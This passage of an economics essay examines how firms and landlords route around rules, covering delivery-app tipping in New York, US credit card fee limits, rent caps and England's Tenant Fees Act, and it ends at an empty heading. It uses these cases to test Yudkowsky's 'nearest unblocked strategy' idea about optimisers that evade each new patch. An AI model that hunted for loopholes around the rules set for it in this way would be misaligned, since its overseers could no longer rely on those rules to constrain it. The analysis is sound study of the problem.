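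Uber Eats and DoorDash changed their apps on the day New York City's pay floor took effect, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Delivery Apps Have Stolen $550M From Workers By Changing How Customers Tip* (2026). They moved tipping from checkout to a separate, easily missed step after the order was placed, and they did this only in New York City. The apps also raised their service fees to help pay for the new wage, and moving the tip made the upfront cost of an order look lower, according to Bloomberg Law's *DoorDash, Uber Cost Drivers $550 Million in Tips, NYC Says* (2026).

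The average tip was $3.66 before the apps moved tipping off the checkout screen, so an app could make that move, add $3.66 to its service fee, and show the average customer the same total as before. People in the StubHub experiment bought more when they saw part of the cost late, so there is reason to expect this to help sales. In New York the part shown late was the tip, which was optional, and many customers evidently didn't pay it.

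*Uber and DoorDash delivery workers missed $550 million worth of tips* (Bitter, 2026) reports that the average tip fell to $0.93 within a week of the change. DCWP later put the average at $0.76, compared with $2.17 on restaurant delivery apps that still asked for a tip at checkout, and estimated that couriers had lost $554 million in tips. The timing makes the redesign the obvious cause of most of the early drop, but it may not explain the whole $554 million, because average tips were well below $3.66 even on the apps that kept the prompt at checkout. Those apps' customers may always have tipped less, or people may have tipped less everywhere once they knew that couriers earned a minimum wage.

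In response, the city has required apps since 26 January 2026 to let customers tip before or during checkout and to include a tip of at least 10% among the options, according to DCWP's *Delivery App Report*. Uber and DoorDash sued before the rule took effect. In July 2026 the mayor's office announced in *Mayor Mamdani Delivers More Than $100 Million for Delivery Workers Since January* that more than $104 million had gone back to workers. The new laws also dealt with couriers' pay, so the total may include money other than tips.

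The evidence from New York is therefore mixed on whether companies respond to each new patch by finding another way around it. They redesigned their apps immediately in response to the pay floor, but they fought the tipping rule in court instead of hiding the prompt somewhere else. If they did find another way to discourage tips, the city still reported large gains by July. The rule's wording may have helped, because specifying what the checkout must contain leaves less room for evasion than banning one particular layout. This resembles Yudkowsky's advice to list what a system may do. But six months is a short test, and in his account a patch can hold until the optimiser's options expand.

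The tipping rule also did not restrict the service fee. In spring 2026 the Federal Trade Commission invited comments on a possible rule against unfair or deceptive delivery fees, and National Taxpayers Union's *FTC Should Exercise Restraint Before Imposing Sweeping Regulations on Food Delivery Platforms* (2026) was one of the replies.

### Company decisions and ranking software

People at the apps clearly chose some of these responses, such as naming a charge the "Chicago Fee". Sullivan also found that the apps raised fixed charges after commission caps but left their percentage service fees unchanged, which looks like a deliberate policy. DoorDash told customers at checkout that the missing tip option came "in response to regulations in New York City". The quote is from an unsigned copy of a news article, *Regulators say DoorDash and Uber Eats chiseled NYC delivery workers*, which mixes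 up some of the city's tip figures, but the message agrees with what the city reported about the redesign.

The cause of the change in restaurant rankings is less clear. Li and Wang call the change strategic, but they observed only the pages the app produced. A manager could have told engineers to favour restaurants that paid the full commission, or the app could have produced the same pages without any such instruction.

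In this invented example, an app ranks restaurants by the commission it expects each time a customer sees a listing. An independent restaurant has a 5% chance of winning a $30 order, and a chain has a 4% chance. At a 30% commission, the independent is worth 45 cents per viewing and the chain 36, so the independent ranks first. The city then caps the independent's commission at 15%. Once staff enter the new rate, the independent's value falls to 22.5 cents and the chain moves to the top, though nobody has changed the ranking code. The software picks the next-best score, regardless of how similar the two restaurants are.

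A ranking model trained on customers' clicks could produce a similar result even without information about commissions. If higher fees or longer waits made customers less likely to click on independent restaurants, the model would learn to show those restaurants less often.

The ranking software could also have caused part of the measured increase in delivery fees without anyone raising a fee. When Li and Wang controlled for the larger share of restaurants from outside the city, the increase shrank from about $0.42 to $0.33, so about a fifth of it was associated with the app listing restaurants farther away. The added minute of delivery time is just as ambiguous. Dispatch software might have sent couriers on longer trips because customers were ordering from farther away, or managers might have decided to spend less on couriers.

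Dates might not show whether a manager or an automatic update lowered independents in the rankings, since either could act on the day a cap began. Comparing 10% caps with 15% caps has the same problem, because either would be more likely to favour other restaurants under the stricter cap. Investigators would need the ranking formula from before April 2020, the record of later changes, and any instructions that accompanied them. If the formula already counted commission and nobody altered it, the cap alone was enough to push independents down the page.

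## Fee limits on US credit cards

American credit cards provide a cleaner test than delivery apps, because Congress limited fees on consumer cards in 2009 but not on small-business cards. Researchers who compared the two kinds of card looked hard for signs that lost fees had been shifted to other charges and found none. In 2024 a regulator tried to cut late fees much further. Some card companies raised other charges before the new limit was due to start, and kept the increases after a court threw the limit out.

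### What the 2009 law did to fees

The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act, or CARD Act, became law in May 2009, and its limits on fees took effect in February and August 2010. Banks could no longer charge customers for exceeding their credit limit unless the customers had agreed to such fees beforehand. Late fees could not exceed $25, or $35 if one of the previous six payments had also been late. The law also banned fees for leaving a card unused.

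In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (2015), Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues measured the law's effects using monthly records of about 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks. They compared changes on consumer cards with changes on small-business cards, which are very similar. Most banks run both from the same department and judge applicants for both by their personal credit scores, and many business owners use their cards for personal spending. Fees and interest on the two had moved in parallel before the law, so a gap that opened afterwards was probably due to it.

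The study expresses fees as a yearly percentage of customers' debt so they can be compared with interest rates. Consumers with credit scores below 660, whom lenders call subprime, had been paying 14.7% a year in fees on top of 19.1% in interest. The law reduced their fees by 5.3 percentage points, or about $58 per account per year. Fees for everyone else fell by 0.5 points, or about $8. Across all borrowers, the reduction was 1.6% of debt, which would be $11.9 billion a year if it applied nationwide.

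Charges for exceeding the credit limit dropped almost to zero in February 2010. Banks mostly kept approving over-limit purchases and stopped charging the fee, although they could have declined the purchases instead. Late fees fell by less. In August 2010 most $40 fees became $25 fees, and by November $35 fees were more common than $25 ones, because enough customers had been late again for the higher maximum to apply. The banks clearly still wanted the money, since they charged about as much as the law allowed.

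### Looking for the lost income

Agarwal and colleagues then checked where banks might have made up the loss. These are their estimates for subprime borrowers from August 2010 onwards.

| Possible response | Change on consumer cards relative to business cards |
|---|---|
| Higher interest on all accounts | Down 0.5 points |
| Higher interest on new accounts | Up 0.2 points |
| Higher fees of other kinds, such as annual fees | Down 0.5 points |
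| Lower running costs, including rewards and marketing | Down 0.7 points |
| Lower credit limits | Up $114, from about $2,800 |
| Fewer new accounts | Almost none, but the estimate is very imprecise |

Only the fall in running costs is statistically significant. If banks cut those costs by reducing rewards or service, they recovered about an eighth of the lost fees that way. Agarwal and colleagues consider the fall too small to matter. It is also weak evidence that customers got a worse card, because they had to estimate each account's costs from totals for a bank's whole card business.

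The best estimate of the offset through interest is therefore about zero, but the researchers can rule out only an offset above 61%. The law could have raised subprime interest by about 3 points without their detecting it. Banks had more freedom to set rates on new accounts, but even there the researchers can rule out an increase large enough to replace all the lost fees. Comparing consumer and business cards also wouldn't reveal an increase that banks applied equally to both. With less than two years of data after the law, the researchers couldn't tell whether banks would eventually invent new fees.

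Card companies sometimes recover part of such losses. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech of the Durbin Amendment, which capped what banks could collect from merchants on debit card purchases. The study found that banks recovered about 30% of the income they lost to the cap.

### Why the banks might have absorbed the loss

Under the CARD Act, banks lost $58 a year on each subprime account, and the study found no sign that they recovered the money. This is a difficult case for anyone who expects a nearest unblocked strategy whenever a rule limits profit, because Yudkowsky's three preconditions all seem to hold: the banks wanted income, they had a large range of possible charges, and Congress had no complete definition of a fair credit card.

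The model could still fit this case if "nearest" means next highest-scoring and compliance happened to be the next most profitable option, but only economics gives a reason to expect that ranking here. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of an offset to low salience and weak competition, the combination for which their formula predicts the least displacement.

The profits suggest that competition was weak. Before the law, card lending earned a return on equity of more than 10%, over five times the average for financial firms at the time, and customers with the lowest credit scores were among the most profitable. Banks could lose a lot of fee income and still have reason to lend.

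The evidence for low salience is less direct. About 8% of accounts incurred a late fee each month before the law, and the cut from $40 to $25 didn't make late payment more common on consumer cards than on business cards. Perhaps customers had never given the fee much thought, but people who forget a bill or can't afford it would also keep paying late, even if they knew the fee. Agarwal and colleagues partly infer low salience from the lack of an offset, so we can't treat it as an independent explanation of that result.

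They also consider whether banks held rates down because they feared more regulation, and think it unlikely. The industry's main lobby group, the American Bankers Association, was publicly arguing that the law had raised interest charges, and a bank that kept its rates low to please Congress would have undermined that argument.

### A neighbouring practice that the law also blocked

A bank that could no longer charge $40 for a late payment might have raised the late payer's interest rate instead. That would have been a nearest unblocked strategy, but the CARD Act restricted it too. Banks had to give 45 days' notice of any increase. They generally couldn't raise the rate on new purchases in an account's first year, or apply a higher rate to existing debt unless the customer was 60 days late.

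*Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market* (Nelson, 2025) studied these restrictions using records from 17 to 19 card companies. Before the law, about half of the accounts that carried debt had at least one discretionary rate increase each year, and afterwards almost none did. Unlike Yudkowsky's programmers, Congress restricted late fees and their obvious substitute, discretionary rate increases, at the same time, which may partly explain why Agarwal and colleagues found no offset.

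Nelson did find a change in how lenders set prices. Before the law, a borrower whose credit score fell by 10 points after opening an account paid about 0.3 percentage points more in interest on average. Afterwards the difference was only 0.07 percentage points. Lenders who can't raise rates on customers who turn out to be risky have to charge for that risk at the start, before they know which customers those will be. Rates for borrowers with similar scores became more alike. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles narrowed from about 7.5 percentage points to 5, and the lowest quarter of rates rose relative to the average, by more than 2 percentage points for subprime borrowers.

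This looks like displacement from later rate increases to higher starting rates, but the lenders didn't recover everything. When Nelson imposed the law's restrictions on a model of the market, the average price borrowers paid fell at every level of credit score, and lenders' profits fell too. But for more than 30% of the safest subprime borrowers, credit now cost more than they were willing to pay.

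In the model, borrowers gain overall because lenders' prices were far above cost before the law, by more than 40% for a typical subprime customer. If margins had been thinner, borrowers would have gained less or might have lost. This evidence, from a different method, supports the competition part of Agarwal and colleagues' explanation. It also means that lenders can move to a neighbouring practice, as the nearest unblocked strategy idea predicts, while the regulation still achieves most of what its supporters wanted.

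### The $8 late fee

In March 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that regulates consumer lending, issued a rule limiting late fees at large card companies to $8 unless they could justify charging more. *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra on the Final Rule* (2024) put the average late fee at $32 and estimated that families would save $10 billion a year. The rule was due to take effect on 14 May.

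The limit on late fees particularly threatened Synchrony and Bread Financial, which specialise in cards for retailers and other brands and have many subprime customers. Late fees made up a larger part of their income than at most lenders, according to the trade publication Payments Dive. At an investor conference in December 2023, three months before the final rule, Bread's chief executive, Ralph Andretta, said, "I want that shoe to drop so we can start mitigating that issue." Bread's preferred options included raising interest rates, and it had already surveyed cardholders to see how they would react.

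Bread's chief financial officer told analysts that the company had begun raising rates on some cards in late 2023 "in anticipation" of the rule, according to NBC New York's *Banks hit credit card users with higher rates in response to regulation* (2024), a CNBC story. PYMNTS's *Credit Card Issuers Raise Rates Ahead of Late Fee Cap* (2024) reports that Bread also abandoned a "soft cap" on its rates. Rocha's *Synchrony hikes interest rates on credit cards to offset late-fee rule* (2024) notes that Synchrony was also raising rates before the May start date, when the rule's survival was very uncertain.

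A federal judge blocked the rule in May, days before it would have taken effect, but the companies continued with their changes. In June, Synchrony's chief financial officer, Brian Wenzel, confirmed that the changes would continue regardless of when the court case ended, according to the campaign group Accountable.US (2024). The company planned to start charging 2% of the purchase price on certain promotional offers in July, or $20 on a $1,000 fridge. By the end of 2024, Synchrony and Bread had raised their interest rates by an average of 3 to 5 points, according to an analyst's estimate in the CNBC story. They had also told customers to expect monthly charges of $1.99 to $2.99 for paper statements.

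A customer who carries $1,000 of new debt for a year pays $30 to $50 more because of the higher rate, and another $24 to $36 if they get paper statements. The rule would have saved that customer $24 for each late payment. Since it never took effect, late payers owed the new charges as well as the old fee.

Measured by the change in each customer's bill, these substitutes were not especially close to a late fee, because they also affected people who had always paid on time. An extra charge on late payers would have been closer. The CARD Act already restricted the most obvious one, a higher rate on a late payer's existing debt, so that earlier patch may have helped push the companies towards increases for everyone. The paper-statement fee does resemble a late fee in another way, because a customer choosing a card at a shop counter is unlikely to think about either.

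### Why act before the limit applied?

The higher rates applied only to new borrowing, so the extra income would build up slowly. A company that waited until the rule took effect to raise its rates would have lost late-fee income for months before the higher rates could make up much of it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that higher rates would earn a company an extra $6 million a month if the $8 limit were in force. If the limit never arrived they would cost it $2 million a month, because each customer they drove away would still have been paying full late fees. If the company thinks the limit will apply with probability q, raising rates early is worthwhile when

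6q > 2(1 − q),

or when q is above 25%. The company could believe that the rule would probably fail in court and still sensibly raise its rates. This kind of displacement requires someone to forecast a rule and plan around it. An optimiser that learned only from penalties it had already received would have had nothing to react to in December 2023.

Lenders may have behaved the same way before the CARD Act. Agarwal and colleagues found a small spike in the number of accounts with rate increases in the two months before it, not enough to raise average interest noticeably. Their data left out cards that work only at one retailer's shops, an important business for Synchrony and Bread, so the study could have missed the lenders most likely to respond. Even among the lenders it covered, a 3-point increase on subprime accounts would have been within its margin of error. The two episodes may therefore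 be less contradictory than they first appear.

### Other reasons for the higher rates

Card rates rose, but the rule may not have caused all of the increase. PYMNTS reports that the American Bankers Association attributed the rise in recent years to a growing number of subprime borrowers, and lenders do need higher rates to cover losses on riskier loans. But the CFPB's *Examining the factors driving high credit card interest rates* found that rates had risen while the share of subprime cardholders was stable and lenders were writing off less debt. In 2021 the gap between card rates and banks' benchmark lending rate reached a record high even though defaults were at record lows.

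That evidence counts against the bankers' explanation for the years it covers. It also makes the late-fee rule a less complete explanation for 2024, because rates had been rising for years before the CFPB issued the rule. Some of the increase of 3 to 5 points might have happened without it. Chi Chi Wu, a lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center (2024), questioned whether Synchrony needed a rate of 34.99% or was raising prices because it could get away with it.

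Lenders also described late fees as a deterrent, and analysts said Synchrony and Bread worried that more customers would default if the fee fell to $8. By this argument, the higher rates were partly protection against bad debts. The CARD Act offers some evidence against this, since cutting the fee from $40 to $25 had no visible effect on how often people paid late. But $8 is a much smaller penalty, and people might start to ignore it.

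The companies' own explanations warrant some caution, because the industry was fighting the rule in court and its members had an interest in blaming it for higher prices. Their lobby group had made much the same claim about the CARD Act, and the account data didn't support it. Still, Bread's executives discussed rate increases with investors as a response to the rule before the CFPB had finalised it, so their explanation is hard to dismiss as an excuse made up afterwards.

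The evidence from other lenders is mixed. Barclays raised rates by 5 points on its Banana Republic and Athleta cards, and Citigroup by 3 points on its Home Depot card and 4 on its Meijer card, but neither would comment to CNBC. Capital One, which had also warned that it would offset the rule, told CNBC that it had left customers' prices alone and held back on some investments instead. The evidence for displacement is mostly the timing of the increases and what executives said. A comparison like the one with business cards in 2010 would help show how much of the increase was due to the rule.

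### Why the rates stayed up

A court vacated the rule in April 2025. *Banks are keeping credit card rates high even after the CFPB rule* (2025), another CNBC story, reports that Synchrony's chief executive, Brian Doubles, told analysts on 22 April that "we don't currently have plans to roll anything back", and that Andretta took a similar position at Bread.

An optimiser that changes course only because of a penalty should return to its original choice once the penalty is gone. But Synchrony and Bread, which never had to give up their late fees, kept the substitutes as well. We can't calculate an offset rate because the rule cost them no income.

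In the invented example, the chance of an $8 limit has fallen to zero and the higher rates cost the company $2 million a month, so the company should reverse them. A company that keeps them either expects another rule or has found that they cost it nothing. The first explanation was plausible in October 2024, when Wenzel said Synchrony had to proceed as though the rule were happening. It was weaker by April 2025, when Doubles said he felt fairly comfortable that the rule was gone.

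The companies may have learned that their customers would tolerate higher rates. Bread's "soft cap" suggests that its managers had been avoiding rates they could lawfully charge, and the threat of losing late fees gave them a reason to try those rates. David Silberman, a banking lawyer who lectures at Yale, similarly argued in Kalkine's copy of the CNBC story that the companies hadn't thought they needed this money before the rule and were now keeping it as a windfall. If he is right, the rule prompted the increases, but the higher rates were profitable without it, so they are only partly a case of displacement.

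Several lenders raised rates at about the same time, which may also have mattered, because a company is less likely to lose customers over a higher price when its rivals have raised theirs too. Retailers had little reason to object either, if Accountable.US is right that Wenzel described the proceeds as benefits to be shared with partners. Neither explanation requires the companies to have coordinated, since the rule gave them all the same reason to reconsider their prices and no company had a reason to cut first after the rule was gone.

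The next restriction might be on interest itself. In January 2026 Synchrony's managers were opposing proposals to cap card rates at 10%, according to PYMNTS's *Synchrony Says BNPL Lifts Sales Without Hurting Cards* (2026). A cap on interest alone would undo the 2024 increases and cut rates much further, but Synchrony could still charge for paper statements and promotional purchases. It would have a much stronger reason to raise those fees than in 2024, and it already has the billing systems to collect them.

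## Rent caps and bans on letting fees

A landlord who may not raise the rent can still put off repairs, and tenants will often stay because other flats cost more. Housing is therefore the main test of displacement into quality, which the capped ferry example illustrated with invented numbers. Landlords in Catalonia and Germany could also move a flat into a category that the cap did not cover. England's rules on letting fees test a remedy much like the one Yudkowsky recommends for AI, because they ban all charges to tenants except those on a permitted list.

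### Repairs

*Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research* (Kholodilin, 2024) reviews a large body of research on rent control. According to the trade publication Multifamily Dive, 13 of the 15 reviewed studies that dealt with upkeep found that it got worse. Kholodilin told the publication's reporter that landlords were trying to preserve their yields by spending less on maintenance and services.

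The count is less decisive than it sounds because much of the older research compares controlled and uncontrolled homes at a single date, as Bressler (2026) points out in *Does Rent Control Affect Housing Quality?* In a 2017 survey of New York City, for instance, 64% of rent-controlled homes had maintenance problems, compared with 47% of unregulated ones. But rent-controlled homes are often older, as the D.C. Policy Center notes in reporting these figures, so some of the gap would probably exist without the rent rules.

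*Effects of Financing Constraints on Maintenance Investments in Rent-Stabilized Apartments* (Seltzer, 2021) draws a better comparison from a change in New York City's rent rules. The city caps yearly rent increases in about a million "rent-stabilised" apartments, but owners who make improvements can add part of the cost to the rent. Until 2011 they could raise the monthly rent by one-fortieth of the cost. A new law reduced this to one-sixtieth in buildings with more than 35 apartments, so a $6,000 kitchen would add $100 a month instead of $150. Smaller buildings kept the old rate. Seltzer matched large stabilised buildings with similar smaller ones and compared their numbers of housing-code violations before and after the change.

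Violations in the larger buildings rose by more than three-quarters of a standard deviation relative to the smaller ones. The result held when Seltzer compared buildings owned by the same company, and when he used only buildings close to the 35-apartment cutoff. He found no such rise in large buildings with unregulated rents. The city issues violations only for homes it finds below legal standards, so the study measures serious neglect, such as leaking roofs, and would not detect changes such as a shabbier lobby.

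The rise was greatest in the third of buildings with the largest mortgages relative to their value, and there was none in the third with the smallest. This doesn't fit well with the theory that owners cut quality because the law had made it less profitable. The law reduced the return on improvements for every owner of a large building, yet those with little debt seem to have kept up their repairs. A shortage of cash explains the pattern better, but Seltzer also describes owners who see little point in paying for work that will benefit the lender if they default. The mortgage data can't distinguish these owners from those who couldn't afford repairs.

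In 2019 a New York law closed several of the ways owners had been raising rents or leaving rent regulation. It ended the rule that deregulated apartments once the rent passed about $2,774 a month. It cut the increase owners could impose between tenants from about 20% to at most 5%. It also reduced the rent increases allowed for improvements, and required owners to get the consent of 51% of tenants, instead of 15%, before converting a building to condominiums.

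Bressler's study of this law, a preliminary draft, compares buildings with and without stabilised apartments, following 53,909 buildings from 2015 to 2024. Immediately hazardous violations, such as a lack of heat or exposure to lead paint, rose by about 21%. Tenants' complaints rose by 8%, and violations, which had taken about 100 days to resolve, took 23 days longer. Owners also became less likely to take out a permit for alterations. Before the law, about 11% of stabilised buildings had one in any six months. The draft gives two different figures for the fall, 1.3 and 1.6 percentage points.

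These estimates need more caution than Seltzer's. Stabilised buildings had nearly three times as many hazardous violations to begin with, and the two groups already had different trends before 2019, except when Bressler compared buildings with similar records. The period also includes the pandemic, which may have affected the two groups' rental income differently. Bressler cites an analysis by the NYU Furman Center that found no visible change in the first nine months. However, a separate comparison by Barr (2025) also found that hazardous violations rose in stabilised buildings from 2019.

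New York's 2019 law comes closest in this evidence to a second patch on rents. When San Francisco extended rent control in 1994, the supply of rental housing in the affected buildings fell by 15%, largely because owners converted or redeveloped them, according to a study that Bressler cites. New York's law made conversion harder, and upkeep then got worse. Owners may have neglected their buildings because it was one of the few ways left to save money, but nobody has shown that those who cut repairs would otherwise have converted.

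Whether neglect is the closest move depends on how long it lasts. By the measure used for the hotel, postponing a coat of paint is a tiny departure, while leaving a building without heating for a winter is a very large one. An owner can get from the first to the second in small steps without ever comparing the two. We also can't calculate an offset rate, because neither study measured how much the owners saved on repairs.

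Some owners in New York clearly acted deliberately, bringing applications for rent increases forward in response to the bill. In June 2019 owners filed 313 applications based on building-wide improvements, compared with an average of 118 a month, and in July they filed 29. Slow neglect doesn't require this kind of planning. A boiler wears out unless someone pays to maintain it, and an owner with less rent coming in may spend less on maintenance.

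Neglect is therefore the human case closest to a mechanical response, but it doesn't always involve a search. Yudkowsky's first precondition is that a choice is made for its consequences. An owner who can't afford to repair a leaking roof hasn't made such a choice. An inspector who sees only the roof can't tell this owner from one who worked out that tenants would put up with the leak.

### Lets that the cap does not cover

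In March 2024 a rent cap took effect in the parts of Catalonia where housing was most scarce. It applied to ordinary long leases but not to seasonal lets, which last less than a year and are meant for people such as students and visiting workers. Ara's *Seasonal rentals in Barcelona have increased by 62% since the price peak* reports that landlords in Barcelona signed 1,449 seasonal contracts in the first quarter of 2024 and 2,347 in the first quarter of 2025, when seasonal contracts made up 24% of new leases.

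Seasonal lets had been spreading for some years, so the cap may not explain the whole increase, but the timing suggests it played a part. Ara's *Seasonal rentals signed in Barcelona in 2024 represent 2.68% of the total* (2025) reports 8,406 seasonal contracts for 2024, 40.8% more than in 2023. That implies an average of about 1,490 contracts per quarter in 2023, so the number was no higher than usual at the start of 2024 and jumped only afterwards.

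*Seasonal rentals remain marginal in Barcelona's property landscape* (Spanish Property Insight, 2025), citing the property owners' chamber, stresses that those 8,406 contracts were equal to only 2.68% of Barcelona's rental homes. That figure compares one year's contracts with all rented homes, including those whose tenants don't plan to move. People looking for a flat see only the new leases, about a quarter of which were seasonal.

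Catalan News' *Barcelona rents down 8.9% a year after cap introduced* (2025) reports that the number of seasonal contracts in Catalonia as a whole rose by 52% in a year, and that their share of all new contracts rose from 6.1% to 11%. If the two figures cover the same period, they imply the following changes for every 100 contracts that landlords signed in early 2024.

| New contracts | Early 2024 | Early 2025 |
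|---|---|---|
| Ordinary leases | 93.9 | 75.0 |
| Seasonal lets | 6.1 | 9.3 |
| Total | 100 | 84.3 |

Even if every additional seasonal let replaced an ordinary lease, the switch would account for only about a sixth of the fall in ordinary leases. Some owners may have sold their flats, and some tenants may have stayed in their homes because the cap had made it harder to find another.

The official count of seasonal lets may also be too low. *Anàlisi de l'Efecte de la Contenció de Rendes* (2024), by the tenants' union Sindicat de Llogateres, says that seasonal lets escape the register of Incasòl, the public agency that holds tenants' deposits. It adds that the shift to seasonal lets has changed the mix of contracts, which affects how to interpret the fall in rents. Barcelona's average rent fell by 8.9% in the first year of the cap. If owners of expensive flats were the most likely to switch,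 the average for ordinary leases would have fallen even if no one's rent had been cut.

Still, the cap seems to have held down rents on the leases it covered. Between early 2024 and the end of 2025, average rents rose 1.6% in the capped areas and 9.4% in towns without a cap, according to Catalan News' *Average rent price in Barcelona now stands at €1,160 per month*. The uncapped towns are cheaper, and their rents may have been catching up for other reasons.

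The Catalan government tried to close the gap within weeks. Cuatrecasas' *Regulation on seasonal rentals in Catalonia* (2024), a law firm's briefing, describes an April 2024 decree that applied the rent rules to seasonal lets and single rooms but needed validation within 30 days. The decree evidently didn't solve the problem, because seasonal lets were still exempt from the price controls a year later. The Local's *Barcelona to limit temporary rent prices so landlords stop skirting rules* (2025) reports this exemption and adds that three-quarters of the city's rental advertisements were for rooms, which owners usually let on seasonal contracts.

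A later law, Act 11/2025, classifies lets by their purpose. Cuatrecasas' *Catalonia regulates seasonal rentals* explains that the rent rules apply, however short the contract, if the tenant needs somewhere to live for work, study, medical treatment or a similar reason, and that the contract must state and prove the purpose. The Act also covers room rentals. Landlords can no longer escape the cap just by writing "eleven months" on the lease. Their next option would be to describe the tenant as a holidaymaker, which is harder to sustain if the tenant works nearby.

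Barcelona's mayor wanted inspections alongside the new rule. His council called seasonal lets the "escape route" and said they had reached 28% of contracts in the second quarter of 2025, according to Diari Catalunya's *Barcelona immediately implements seasonal rental regulation and urges Catalan Government to inspect*. Catalan News later reported a fall of 1,233 in seasonal contracts across Catalonia, but its figures stop at the end of 2025, which is too early to attribute the fall to the Act.

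#### Furniture in Germany

Germany's 2015 rent brake generally stops landlords in designated areas from charging a new tenant more than 10% above the usual local rent. It does not apply to temporary lets. Landlords of furnished flats can add a furniture surcharge, which tenants find hard to check because there is no uniform way to calculate it, as iwd's *Neue Regeln für möbliertes Wohnen* (2026) explains. By the last quarter of 2025, furnished or temporary lets made up 17% of listings nationally, a quarter in the eight largest cities and a third in Munich, according to IamExpat's *German rents rise twice as fast as inflation in Q4 2025*.

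Berlin's mayor complained that a landlord needed only to put a chair in the flat to get around the rent cap. IW (2026), a paper from an employer-funded research institute, repeats stories of landlords who put a shoe cupboard in the hall and demanded a large surcharge. If the stories are true, this is about as close a substitute for the banned practice as possible, because the tenant gets nearly the same flat at nearly the old price. A seasonal let in Barcelona is an equally close substitute for a student leaving in June, but a much less close one for a family that must find another home within the year.

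In *Mehr möblierte Wohnungen*, Oberst and Voigtländer (2026) of IW doubt that evasion explains most of the German figures. They say that the number of furnished flats on offer has risen only moderately and that their share has grown mainly because ordinary listings have become scarce. The arithmetic is sound, since if 20 of 100 listings are furnished and 20 of the ordinary ones disappear, the furnished share rises from 20% to 25% with no increase in furnished listings. But this doesn't explain why the ordinary listings disappeared, and some of those flats could have moved to the furnished market. Oberst and Voigtländer accept that some landlords may be using furniture to get around the rent brake.

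Prognos' *Bedarf und Wirkungen möblierten Wohnens auf Zeit* (2026) accepts that the share of furnished and temporary lets has risen markedly, especially in cities under the rent brake, but attributes much of this to demand from foreign workers on temporary permits and students from abroad. The furnished-letting platform Wunderflats (2026) reports an analysis by the ifo economic institute that found no systematic displacement of ordinary lets and put temporary furnished homes at 0.7% to 0.8% of the rental stock. Wunderflats has a commercial interest in that conclusion. A study for BBSR, Germany's federal building research institute, describes landlords as seeking and finding loopholes.

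Cities under the brake are also likely to attract many foreign workers and students, so both explanations predict growth in the same places. Comparing cities with similar demand but different rent rules would help separate the two explanations.

Some German landlords may openly charge more than the rent brake allows instead of finding a substitute. The Deutscher Mieterbund's *FactSheet DMB Mietenmonitor 2025* (2025) found that 21.8% of the advertised Berlin flats it covered were furnished, at an average of €20.54 per square metre, but it also reports suspected open breaches of the brake among unfurnished flats. If tenants rarely challenge their rent, the banned price remains the landlord's best option, as it did for the hotel that faced only a small expected fine.

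The remedies under discussion in Germany are mild. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung des Mieterschutzes bei der Vermietung* (2026), a bill from the upper house, would make landlords disclose, on request, the facts behind a furniture surcharge. According to Wunderflats (2026), a duty to state the surcharge separately was still planned in July 2026. It is therefore too early to tell from Germany how landlords would respond to a patch.

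### England's list of permitted payments

Before June 2019, letting agents in England could charge tenants for things like reference checks while also charging the landlord. The Tenant Fees Act 2019 bans all payments except those on a short list, which Shelter's *Tenancy fees* sets out. The list includes rent, limited fees for late rent, a capped tenancy deposit and a capped holding deposit to reserve the home. A newly invented charge, such as a "welcome-pack fee", is therefore illegal without a new rule against it.

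Agents could still recover the money by charging landlords more, and landlords could then raise the rent, which is on the list of permitted payments with no limit on its level. The draft bill had also permitted uncapped "default fees" for things like a lost key, with no limit on what counted. Terry reports in *Letting Agents admit they'll exploit loophole in draft Tenant Fees Bill*, a post for the housing charity Shelter, that agents told a parliamentary committee these fees would be "increased severely" to replace the banned ones. Shelter wanted agents to charge only the proven cost, such as £10 for a key.

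The present list is much tighter. The episode shows that a permitted list can fail when one entry is vague, because an agent who can't invent a fee can relabel it as a permitted one. It also shows an unusual advantage of regulating people, who sometimes announce their next move while the rule is still a draft. In this case they may have been bluffing to weaken the bill, but the warning was useful either way.

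Propertymark, the agents' trade body, published a forecast that tenants would pay £103 a year more in rent and that 4,000 jobs would be lost. *The Equilibrium Effects of Regulating Junk Fees* (Bakker and Datta, 2025) tested such predictions with data that matched landlords to their agents. It found that the Act saved tenants £376 per tenancy, about 4% of a typical year's rent. Agents lost £288 and landlords £74, and the remaining £14 came from efficiency gains as business moved to more productive agents. The paper found no sign that agents or landlords had left the market.

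Agents thus passed about a quarter of the cost to landlords. They could not pass on more because some landlords would have changed agent. Bakker and Datta found that the Act did not raise rents. The low salience of the fees helps to explain this, and the evidence for low salience is more direct than in the credit card study. *Avenging the tenants* (Bakker and Datta, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, found that tenants' demand did not respond at all when fees fell. In the later version, Bakker and Datta estimate that if tenants had taken the fees fully into account, they would have saved only a little over half as much, and landlords would have gained the rest.

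Letting agents rejected the finding and pointed to much higher rents, according to The Negotiator's *Property industry rejects Tenant Fees Act 'success' claim*. But those complaints don't separate the Act's effect from other causes of rent rises. Scotland's earlier ban on fees had at most a negligible and short-lived effect on rents, according to Shelter's *Letting agent fees ban is great news* (2016). Shelter quotes a 2015 survey of 1,071 private landlords in which only 2% gave higher agents' fees as a reason for raising the rent. Shelter campaigned for the English ban, but its conclusion fits Bakker and Datta's.

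The evidence on compliance is thin. *Private renters save almost £900 million in England*, by the tenants' campaign group Generation Rent, reports 68 tribunal cases under the Act in six years. Tenants won back at least part of the money in 72% of them. The low number of cases could mean that agents mostly obey or that tenants rarely find a tribunal worth the trouble. The most common dispute was over holding deposits that landlords or agents had failed to return, often after a tenancy fell through. A holding deposit is on the permitted list, so these disputes are about the misuse of a lawful payment. We would expect such misuse under a closed list, although some cases may have been honest disagreements about who had pulled out.

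The Act may also have changed which tenants landlords accept. Property118's *Generation Rent claims Tenant Fees Act saves money for renters* (2025), an article from the landlord press, says that the limits on deposits have caused trouble for pet owners. A landlord who can't ask for a larger deposit to cover damage by a dog might choose a tenant without one, and no list of permitted payments would prevent that choice.

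We can't credit the Act's list of permitted payments with all of its success, because the 2009 limits on credit card fees had no such list and still produced no measurable offset. Inattentive customers and weak competition could explain both results. The dispute over default fees is better evidence about the list itself, because agents had said which entry they meant to use and Parliament narrowed it.

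### What "rent" still allowed

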